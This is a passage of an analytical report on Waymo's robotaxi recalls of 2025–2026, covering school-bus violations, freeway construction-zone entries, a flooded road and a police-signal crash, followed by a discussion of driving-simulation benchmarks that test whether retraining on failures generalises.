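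A fault that has not yet caused a crash does not affect the average crash rate. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to correct how its cars drove around construction sites. Yet *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on Tucson.com, found no crash related to freeway construction in NHTSA's data for Phoenix. To find out whether a patch has fixed such a fault, Waymo or a regulator has to count failures per encounter, such as illegal passes per stopped school bus, before and after the update.

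## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and other drivers have to stop and wait. During 2025 and early 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past buses that were stopped this way in Austin and Atlanta, though they hit nobody. Austin's school district has cameras on its buses, and its records cover the failure from before the patch to well after it.

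### A rule older than the cars

Developers could learn the requirement to stop for school buses from state law, without road experience. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, notes that all 50 states and the District of Columbia require drivers going in either direction to stop for a loading school bus on a two-lane road without a median. State laws differ for wider roads. In Texas, drivers must stop and remain stopped.

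Waiting protects a child who steps out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see. In its recall report, Waymo stressed that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, which apparently involved no bus, shows the limits of that ability. A girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even a very fast reaction did not prevent a collision that a stationary car would have avoided.

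### How a new prediction method set the cars moving

Waymo traced the school bus violations to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In its report, which NHTSA published as recall 25E084, Waymo says that the requirement to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on conflicted with the requirement to avoid obstructing priority vehicles. Waymo counted both public buses and school buses as priority vehicles. The second requirement is sensible too, as San Francisco's complaints about Cruise had shown.

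Both requirements were in place before August. The new release changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After a car had slowed or stopped for a school bus, the ADS now sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for clearing the way then took precedence, and the car drove past the flashing lights.

By Waymo's account, this was a regression. It would have been hard to find by testing the prediction software alone. The new method may well have predicted most road users better than the old one. Its mistakes about school buses mattered only because another feature acted on them.

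With Waymo's update, the ADS no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This should work regardless of why the ADS determines that it is blocking the bus, as long as it detects the bus and its signals. If Waymo had only corrected the prediction, the two requirements would still have conflicted, and any later mistake of the same kind would have set the cars moving again.

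The ranking became a requirement only after the incidents, although the traffic law behind it already existed. An engineer comparing the two features could have written it in one sentence before the release. Waymo does not explain in the recall report why its validation layer, which can block paths that break traffic laws, did not stop the cars.

### From the first known case to the recall

In Waymo's first known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted.

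On the same day, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and the video spread widely. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car approaching the right side of the bus from a side street and stopping. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Neither document establishes whether this was the event Waymo had found.

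Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta case, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. It said that the bus was blocking a driveway the Waymo car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, a new ranking of requirements would not have helped, because the car could not detect the signals that should have kept it still. A human driver would probably have recognised a school bus from the side and guessed why it had stopped.

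NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one report, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. That month, officials at the Austin school district realised that their cameras had already recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars. On 29 October, the district's lawyer asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and to fix the problem immediately. Waymo approved its hotfix the next day.

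The rollout began on 5 November. That day, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. The district took this to mean the problem was solved, but most of the fleet may still have been running the old version.

Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November, the latest on 14 November. All five happened during the rollout of the hotfix, which Waymo finished on 17 November, though some press reports have mistakenly placed them after that date. The cars involved may not have received the hotfix yet, so the five violations show that Waymo's letter was premature, but not that the hotfix had failed.

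The violation on 14 November was still alarming because a car on South First Street stopped for a student crossing in front of it, then accelerated before the student had left the road. Waymo told the Austin broadcaster KXAN that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. That may be accurate if "path" means the strip of road directly ahead. But the law protects children for the whole crossing, including when they drop something and turn back.

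The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee they would obey the law. The restriction would have changed the ODD instead of the software. It would have taken effect at once and worked against every cause of the violations, including those nobody had diagnosed. Waymo would also have lost more than eight hours of service on every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo refused, and its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance to a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

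On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office also asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped operating at those hours, whether it had an appropriate fix, and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo decided to recall its 3,067 systems, and it filed the recall on 10 December.

### Violations that the diagnosis did not explain

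In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. By the time of the filing, the schools had counted about twice as many violations. Austin's had counted 19, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that Atlanta's school district had counted six. Some of the gap may exist because a violation on video does not always lead to a citation. The remaining violations must have had other causes, or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault.

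The dates also suggest other causes. Atlanta's schools counted violations from May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo says the fault first appeared with that release, so the fault cannot explain any violations that spring. Austin's count starts in the first week of school in August, but the release did not reach most cars until mid-September.

The videos also differ. Waymo's diagnosis fits a car that stops for a bus and then drives around it, as KXAN saw in several videos. In others, the car drove past the first stop arm, braked abruptly beside the bus, and then passed the second arm. That looks more like a car that noticed the signals too late. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign,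 and that some did not stop at all. Failing to stop is a different problem from stopping and then following the wrong requirement.

Waymo seems to have known that the conflict was only part of the problem, because the November release also included other, unspecified improvements for school buses. Its recall defined the defect as cars starting again too early, so someone outside Waymo who relied on the recall report would not learn of any other way the cars could pass a stopped bus.

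### Four hours with seven buses

The next known violation came on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout had finished. The district said this violation showed that the programming changes had not resolved the issue, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. The five November violations could have involved cars still waiting for the hotfix, but this one could not.

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the district's buses and car parks for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh said his staff did everything Waymo asked during the four-hour session. The "unfortunate part," he said, was that Waymo "had another two or three violations" afterward.

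Staged sessions like this let a developer record lights and stop arms of different designs from many angles, without children nearby. That helps if the cars have trouble recognising a particular type of bus. It is less useful for failures that depend on traffic, road layout or the position of another priority vehicle, because a car park has none of these. Waymo may not have had time to turn the recordings into a new release before the later violations, so those violations do not prove that the session was useless.

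In one of those violations, on 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus, according to Blad. Two more followed on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. School Transportation News reports a total of 24 violations in the district as of mid-January, while Blad reports 23.

The patch did not end the violations in Austin. It may have made them rarer, but the record up to January is too short to show it. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and four or five more by the middle of January. About eight weeks passed between the end of the rollout and 14 January. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the old average of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight violations. Assuming that violations happen independently, a count as low as four or five would occur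 10% to 20% of the time even if the patch had no effect.

### A question to Michigan

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

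An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. Meanwhile, the Waymo car had sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff advise driverless cars but don't steer them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed it.

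On the evidence NTSB has published, the failure on 12 January was different from the one in the recall report. The November patch changed what the ADS should do once it has detected that a school bus has its signals on. On 12 January, the ADS had not detected this, so it stopped as a precaution and referred the question to a person. The wrong answer removed its reason to wait or to apply the rule for active signals, so even a perfect ranking of requirements could not have prevented the failure.

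NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer. The agent may have had a poor image or too little time, or may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the cars driving past. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since it asks two things at once. The software would receive the same "No" whether the vehicle was not a school bus or was one with its signals off.

The right correction depends on the explanation. Waymo could train the network on more pictures of flashing lights, so that its cars need remote help less often. It could also rewrite the question, give agents a better view, or train them better. Or it could limit the effect of an agent's answer, for example by requiring a second agent to confirm a "No" whenever the cameras show a possible stop arm. Cruise lacked a similar rule, which would have kept its car still after a collision until someone had checked for a person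 underneath. Waiting at a school bus usually takes only a minute or two, while driving on could kill a child. Waymo would still have to keep its cars from waiting too long behind parked buses, and a remote agent is a reasonable way to do that.

NHTSA had already suspected that remote assistance might play a part. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, it asked Waymo about the role of remote staff and the criteria they used to decide whether a car could proceed past a stopped school bus. The violation on East Oltorf Street came eight days before Waymo's 20 January deadline to answer.

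NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. It determines probable causes and issues safety recommendations, but it cannot enforce rules. As of November 2026, it does not appear to have published a finding on the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest. NTSB has since added at least one more case, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

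### Human drivers and the missing denominator

Five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning, four of them before the Waymo car did. NewsNation reported that the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses since August 2025. Hafezizadeh puts the total at a little over 7,000 a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but human drivers clearly account for nearly all of the violations. Blad cites survey-based estimates from an association of state school transport directors that human drivers commit about 42 million violations a year nationwide.

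When NTSB opened its investigation, Peña said Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported. He may be right, but the citations can't be used to establish that. Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the human drivers would commit more violations in total even if each of them were far more careful. A fair comparison must account for how many times each group met a stopped school bus and had to wait for it.

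Austin's cameras count violations but not all the drivers who stop. The following table uses the real numbers of violations with hypothetical numbers of encounters:

| | Violations | Encounters (hypothetical) | Violations per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 6,700 | 2,000,000 | 3.4 |
| Waymo, if its cars met few stopped buses | 19 | 2,000 | 9.5 |
| Waymo, if its cars met many | 19 | 20,000 | 0.95 |

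With the same 19 violations, Waymo's cars could be almost three times worse than human drivers or more than three times better, depending on how often they had to stop for a school bus. Peña has said that they handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States. He did not say how many of those were in Austin, or whether they include buses that are moving or across a median, for which a car may not have to stop. Waymo could work out the number of required stops from its logs, and NHTSA's letter of 3 December asked for that number for each car.

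The East Oltorf Street incident cannot be used to calculate a rate either. NTSB examined that stop because a Waymo car had driven past the bus. Federal investigators would seldom examine a stop where the Waymo car waited and human drivers did not.

Citations also affect human drivers and robotaxi fleets differently. Austin recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it began working with its current camera company in 2024, and Hafezizadeh attributes the fall since then to fewer repeat offenders. A fine can change the habits of only the driver who receives it. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a good correction should stop the whole fleet from repeating a violation. The shared software also means that a bad release can spread a fault to thousands of cars.

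A lower rate than human drivers have would not settle the legal question. Vishay Nihalani, a product director at Waymo, accepted this when he told Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also had to follow the rules.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later violations. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), a blog post about the filing, adds that NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin and keeps Waymo's count and the total confidential.

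The rate of violations may have fallen after the remedy even if most of the incidents came later. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished correcting it, and much more time has passed since. If 60 percent of the incidents fell in a period four times as long as the one before the remedy, the number per week would still have dropped by more than 60 percent. Waymo's cars may also have met more buses in the later period, and the publicity probably led more people to report violations. The public cannot tell whether the rate fell without knowing when the incidents happened and how often the cars encountered stopped school buses. But any violations by updated cars, whatever their cause, mean that the remedy did not make the fleet obey the law.

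The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is compatible with the violation on 25 March. If accurate, Waymo's claim is much stronger evidence than the Austin count from December and January. About 32 weeks passed between the March violation and the opening of the query. Subtracting 12 weeks for the summer holidays leaves 20, in which Austin's old average would have produced about 30 violations, so chance cannot plausibly explain a count of zero.

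Citations are an incomplete measure, however. A camera has to record the violation, and somebody has to review it and send a ticket, so a violation in a city without cameras on its buses may leave no record outside Waymo. The company also did not say what it had improved. It might have changed the driving software, the instructions to its remote staff, or the routes its cars take when buses are running, and some of these changes would carry over to a new city better than others. Violations continued for four months after the November hotfix, so that hotfix alone cannot explain a clean record since March.

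## Waymo in closed freeway lanes and on flooded roads, 2026

In April 2026, Waymo began restricting where its cars could drive, a remedy similar to one it had refused when Austin's school district asked it to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. It took its cars off freeways after some drove into closed lanes, and kept the fleet away from roads that seemed likely to flood after one car drove into a flood. Both measures narrow the ODD but leave the fault in the software, so safety depends on how reliably the restrictions keep cars away from these conditions and on when the developer lifts them.

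### Ramps in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

Waymo's cars began driving on Phoenix freeways without a safety driver in 2024, at first with employees on board, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo launched freeway driving more widely in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

The first failures that Waymo lists in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) came five months later, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a car in Phoenix failed to recognise a ramp closure sign and drove past it into a planned freeway construction zone. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which had also approved the school bus hotfix, began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures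 and response to them. Waymo doesn't describe these measures further. The term suggests steps such as adding announced closures to the cars' maps, which would not require new driving software.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove into freeway lanes where construction was under way, passing between the cones that separated their own lane from the closed one beside it. Mitigations aimed at closed ramps would have done little here, because the cars were already on the freeway. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. The pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, where freeway service had started only that month.

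In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride he took that May. He said the lanes were merging and he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, but the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. CBS News does not establish whether his car was one of the seven.

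The failures came in groups because the cars share their software, so a row of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, so they gave Waymo fewer than 13 distinct examples to learn from. Once one car has entered a closure by mistake, Waymo can route all the others away from it, which human drivers have no equivalent way to do, but only if a person or system recognises the mistake quickly enough.

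### Two causes and a remedy in several parts

Waymo gives two causes for the Bay Area entries. The first is a conflict between requirements, like the one that had sent its cars past school buses. The ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards and too little to staying out of the construction zone. Waymo does not name these hazards. A car might, for example, be in a lane that is about to end, with a slow truck ahead and fast traffic on one side. On the other side, a gap between two cones leads to an empty lane. Software that ranks any risk of a collision above a lane closure would steer the car into the empty lane, even though there may be workers a few hundred metres ahead.

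The second cause is that the ADS did not recognise the construction zone. More training examples of cones and signs could help with this, but not with the first cause, where the software may have recognised the zone and entered it anyway. Waymo joins the two causes with "and/or", so the number of cars affected by each is not public.

The new software addresses both by recognising freeway construction zones better and giving them a more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if the first two changes fail. At 35 mph, a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph and stops in a much shorter distance. But slowing on an open freeway after a false alarm risks a rear-end crash. Waymo had to choose how much evidence of a construction zone justifies slowing down, and it has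 not published that threshold.

The remedy also improves how the software responds to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them, and it gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that has entered one.

These details come from an amended filing of 2 July. The first version NHTSA published, dated 17 June, mentions only plans for software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Neither version includes test results, such as how many staged or simulated closures the new software avoided.

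Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. That wording implies a gradual return, so passengers in some cities may well have had to wait until July. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* gives the date of the resumption only as "in the summer".

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

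Waymo expanded its freeway service after the return. It added Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It apparently also added the sixth generation of its driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth generation because the fleet's other cars could not yet drive on freeways without a driver, but the November freeway recall covered both.

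Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the new recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's DMV singled out two events at the end of this period. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all traffic behind them. The car drove onto the shoulder for a short distance before the police blocked it.

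The June remedy, as Waymo described it, would not have covered the I-280 traffic break. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and none of the accounts of the I-280 event mention construction. There were also no cones to recognise, because patrol cars closed the road. Waymo had written the remedy around construction zones, where the events that prompted it took place. A broader remedy would have required the car to stay out of any closed part of the road, whether it was closed with a sign, cones or a police car.

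On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). This wording suggests that the update kept cars away from known closures rather than making them better at recognising closures. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes marked closed by cones.

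The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest events happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections for similar events in May. The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. It will remain until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions" to the department, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* counts this as the second freeway pause since the 2025 launch, leaving out the restriction that followed the Phoenix events in April.

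In June, Waymo decided for itself that its remedy was adequate and resumed service. Since the ban, the California DMV has to accept the evidence before the cars can return there. It wants proof that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, a wider requirement than the one Waymo had set itself.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, according to Waymo, a car may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances" and keep driving there. The defect is thus no longer limited to construction zones, so the correction should be broader. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software remedy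 and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### An officer out of sight

Waymo reversed the order for the second recall, 26E087, finishing the patch before it filed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a blog post on the filings, describes the crash behind it. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

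The car recognized and followed the signal, but it treated the instruction as valid only while it detected the person who had given it. It needed a rule that an order to stop remains in force until somebody lifts it. That rule needs an exception because an officer may walk away without waving the car on. The car then has to request help from a person or find other evidence that the officer has left, or it will block the intersection indefinitely.

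Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The school bus hotfix had taken less than two months from the first known case. This update may have taken longer because the problem was harder, since the software had to keep track of an instruction instead of reranking two existing requirements. AutoSpies also mentions discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control, which may explain why the recall came later than the patch. In those four months, Waymo does not appear to have kept its cars away from intersections where police were directing traffic. That would have been difficult, because officers often take over an intersection after an accident or a power failure, which can't be mapped in advance.

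### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April, the day Waymo's committee began reviewing the Phoenix closures, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Floodwater swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable" floodwater and proceeded at reduced speed. The defect, as the recall defines it, is that on higher-speed roads the car may slow down but not stop for a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. A data engine that responded to the accident by collecting more pictures of floods could therefore have improved detection, which had already worked.

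Waymo left the cause field in the filing blank. The designers may have meant to avoid needless stops, since slowing down is the right response to a large puddle and a car that stops in a 40 mph lane risks being hit from behind. But driving into deep water can destroy the car and kill anyone in it, which is far worse than the few minutes' delay a needless stop usually causes.

Depth is hard to judge because a camera or laser scanner detects the surface of the water but not the road underneath. A detailed map of the dry road could help, because the position of the water's edge on the map would indicate the depth, though not if the current had washed the road away. A simpler rule would require the car to stop and then ask remote staff or turn around, unless it has evidence that the water is shallow.

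On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the ODD by using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. It also suspended its San Antonio service until the software fix was ready, according to CarScoops. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 systems as they were "prior to operational changes made on April 20", so all of them had received the interim remedy before the recall. Nothing in the filing indicates that the software itself had become more likely to stop for a flood.

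The selective limits did not keep the cars out of water, and Waymo had to replace them with a general limit. CBS News reports that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. CBS does not give the dates of these events or the streets' speed limits. The streets may have been slower ones that the restrictions left open, or they may have flooded when the weather controls indicated a low risk.

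NHTSA accepted the interim measures only as a temporary solution. In a letter of 11 May, it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). No amended report appears to have become public by the end of November 2026. Waymo may have improved the software since then without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that its cars now stop at flooded roads.

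### How cars got past the limits

The number of times a fleet drives into a dangerous condition is roughly:

N × (1 − c) × f

N is the number of times the cars would encounter the condition without a limit, c is the share of those encounters that the limit prevents, and f is the chance that a car drives in when it encounters the condition. A patch lowers f, and a limit raises c.

Suppose a fleet would meet 200 flooded roads a year and drive into half of them. A limit that prevents 90 percent of the encounters still leaves 10 entries a year. If the fleet doubles, there are 20, even though the limit works as well as before. Without a patch, only a limit that prevents every encounter brings entries to zero.

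Waymo could achieve this on freeways, because a map shows exactly where they are. It could not do so for floods without suspending service, because it had to predict where water would collect. Heavy rain can flood an underpass within minutes, and a list of roads that have flooded before will omit some that flood next. A selective limit therefore needs its own way of detecting danger, and that can fail just as the detection software in the car can. The limits Waymo used in 2026 differed mainly in how much they left to prediction:

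| Limit | What it excluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway restriction from April | Freeway driving, to an extent Waymo has not described, until it had better information on closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| Freeway pause from 19 May | Driverless freeway trips | Waymo reported no entries during the pause, but eight incidents from 1 October, after the return |
| Update of 6 November | Apparently some known lane closures | Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
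| California ban and national pause, November | Driverless freeway trips | Still in force at the end of November |
| Flood limits from 20 April | Higher-speed roads, when and where flooding seemed likely | Cars entered flooded streets in May |

Waymo's complete freeway pause from May to June worked while it lasted. The failure came after Waymo lifted the pause, so the evidence that the new software was ready was too weak.

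That evidence is difficult to get from road experience. Suppose that cars with the old software entered one freeway closure in every 500 they met. If a patch changed nothing, the cars would still have an 82 percent chance of meeting the next 100 closures without entering one. Waymo would need about 1,500 closures without an entry before it could reject a failure rate of one in 500 with 95 percent confidence. This assumes that the closures are independent, which they are not when many cars pass the same cones on the same night. Simulation and closed courses can supply that many trials much faster, but only for arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles that engineers have thought to build.

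The gaps in Waymo's record also show that a period without reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. About five months passed between the public launch and the first event in the June filing. A second gap of 14 weeks ran from the return to freeways to the start of the period covered by the November recall. If the cars entered no closed lanes in those 14 weeks, chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at the rate seen in October and early November, there would have been about 21 incidents. A later software release may have introduced a regression. Autumn may have brought more roadwork, or the larger freeway service may have encountered kinds of closure absent from the earlier data. Waymo may also simply have started its count on 1 October. Each explanation would call for a different correction, and the public accounts of the recall do not show which is right.

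Fleet growth makes the number of entries into closures harder to interpret. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, an increase of nearly half. With more cars on more freeways, entries can rise even as each car becomes less likely to make the mistake. The DMV, like the Austin school district, could see the entries but not how many closures Waymo's cars had avoided.

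Withdrawing from freeways also stops the fleet from recording how its driverless cars handle closures. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which restores some of this data. But a specialist should take over before the car passes the cones, so engineers have to simulate whether the car would have driven through. They would also need to count unnecessary takeovers, because otherwise a cautious specialist would make the software look worse than it is.

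### Twenty-four cars and no reported injury

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 entries into closed lanes in the autumn, and its June filing mentions none from the 13 in the spring. These failures came to light before they hurt anyone, which is how a data engine is supposed to work. Waymo's freeway record is better than Cruise's or Uber's in one important respect, because Waymo treated entering a closed lane as a serious failure in itself and restricted service without waiting for a crash.

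Twenty-four entries are too few to show that such mistakes are harmless. If each had carried a 12 percent chance of injuring someone, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no injuries. The true risk is probably much lower than 12 percent, but the count alone is not enough to establish that. The evidence is even weaker because several cars entered the same closures and would have met similar conditions. If one closure happened to have no workers near the cones, every car that entered it was less likely to injure someone.

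The San Antonio car that ended up in a creek injured nobody partly because it was empty. The software would presumably have made the same decision with passengers on board. Even an empty car can hit construction workers, who stand in a closed lane because they expect traffic to stay out of it and may have their backs to an approaching car.

The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, but that rate doesn't count the times its cars enter closed lanes without hitting anything. The DMV acted on the entries themselves. The ban will also shift some freeway trips from robotaxis to human drivers, so whether it reduces injuries overall depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways. The human benchmark on Waymo's safety website excludes freeways.

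## Whether training on past failures prevents new ones

When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again in the autumn of 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether the June update had failed on the old kind of closure or the cars had encountered new kinds. Researchers can distinguish these cases in simulation, because they know what a model has trained on and can change one detail of a scene at a time.

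Suppose a car has driven between two cones into a closed lane. The narrowest correction keeps it out of the lane in that one recording. A wider correction covers a family of scenarios, which engineers create by varying the number of cones, the light and the traffic. A network that has learned the general rule stays out of any closed lane, even one that a patrol car blocks. Engineers can test the recording and the family directly, but they can test the rule only on a sample of closures, because nobody can list every way to close a lane. If every scenario in the family contains orange cones, a network can pass them all by reacting to the cones, without learning the rule.

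### Removing the cones

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) reports a very similar failure in PlanT 2.0, a learned planner tested in the driving simulator CARLA. PlanT 2.0 gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it doesn't have to recognise them in camera images. It scored 100 out of 100 at a familiar construction site. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large construction warning in place, the score fell to 0, a failure that a regression test with the usual cones would have missed. The planner also swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone might.

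Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that the models have not trained on. Across seven learned models, the success rate averaged 22.8 percent lower on the changed routes. TransFuser++ did best on the changed routes, though its success rate fell from 78.5 to 61.1 percent. *AutoAgent0* (2026) gives results for a newer model, BevAD, whose success rate fell from 83.3 to 68.7 percent.

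The size of the drop depended on the kind of change. Among the four strongest models, a combined score fell by 7 percent when the car had to slow down for something that looked unusual, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, but by 54 percent when the car needed a behaviour that the training data rarely shows, such as stopping because trucks block the whole road.

A rule-based planner with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3 percent of the changed routes, so those routes can be driven. But the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so its success is not evidence that written rules generalise better.

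Fail2Drive shows that passing familiar scenarios proves little about a model. It tests finished models without retraining them on the failures it finds, so it does not measure how much that retraining would improve them.

### Practising on reconstructed failures

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, measured that gain. They trained a base model to imitate human driving in about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of real journeys. They then searched the same scenes for failures and found 5,340 in which the model's planned path would hit something or leave the road.

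The researchers used these recordings to build 3D scenes that software can render from new camera positions. A second model varied the traffic, for example by making a nearby car head for the same spot as the test car. The researchers trained the driving model in these scenes with reinforcement learning, then tested it on 288 difficult scenes from separate recordings. The model succeeded if it drove for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

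| Further training | Plan score, common scenes | Plan score, rare scenes | Success when driving, rare scenes | Progress when driving, rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 87.7 | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of failures | 88.5 | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
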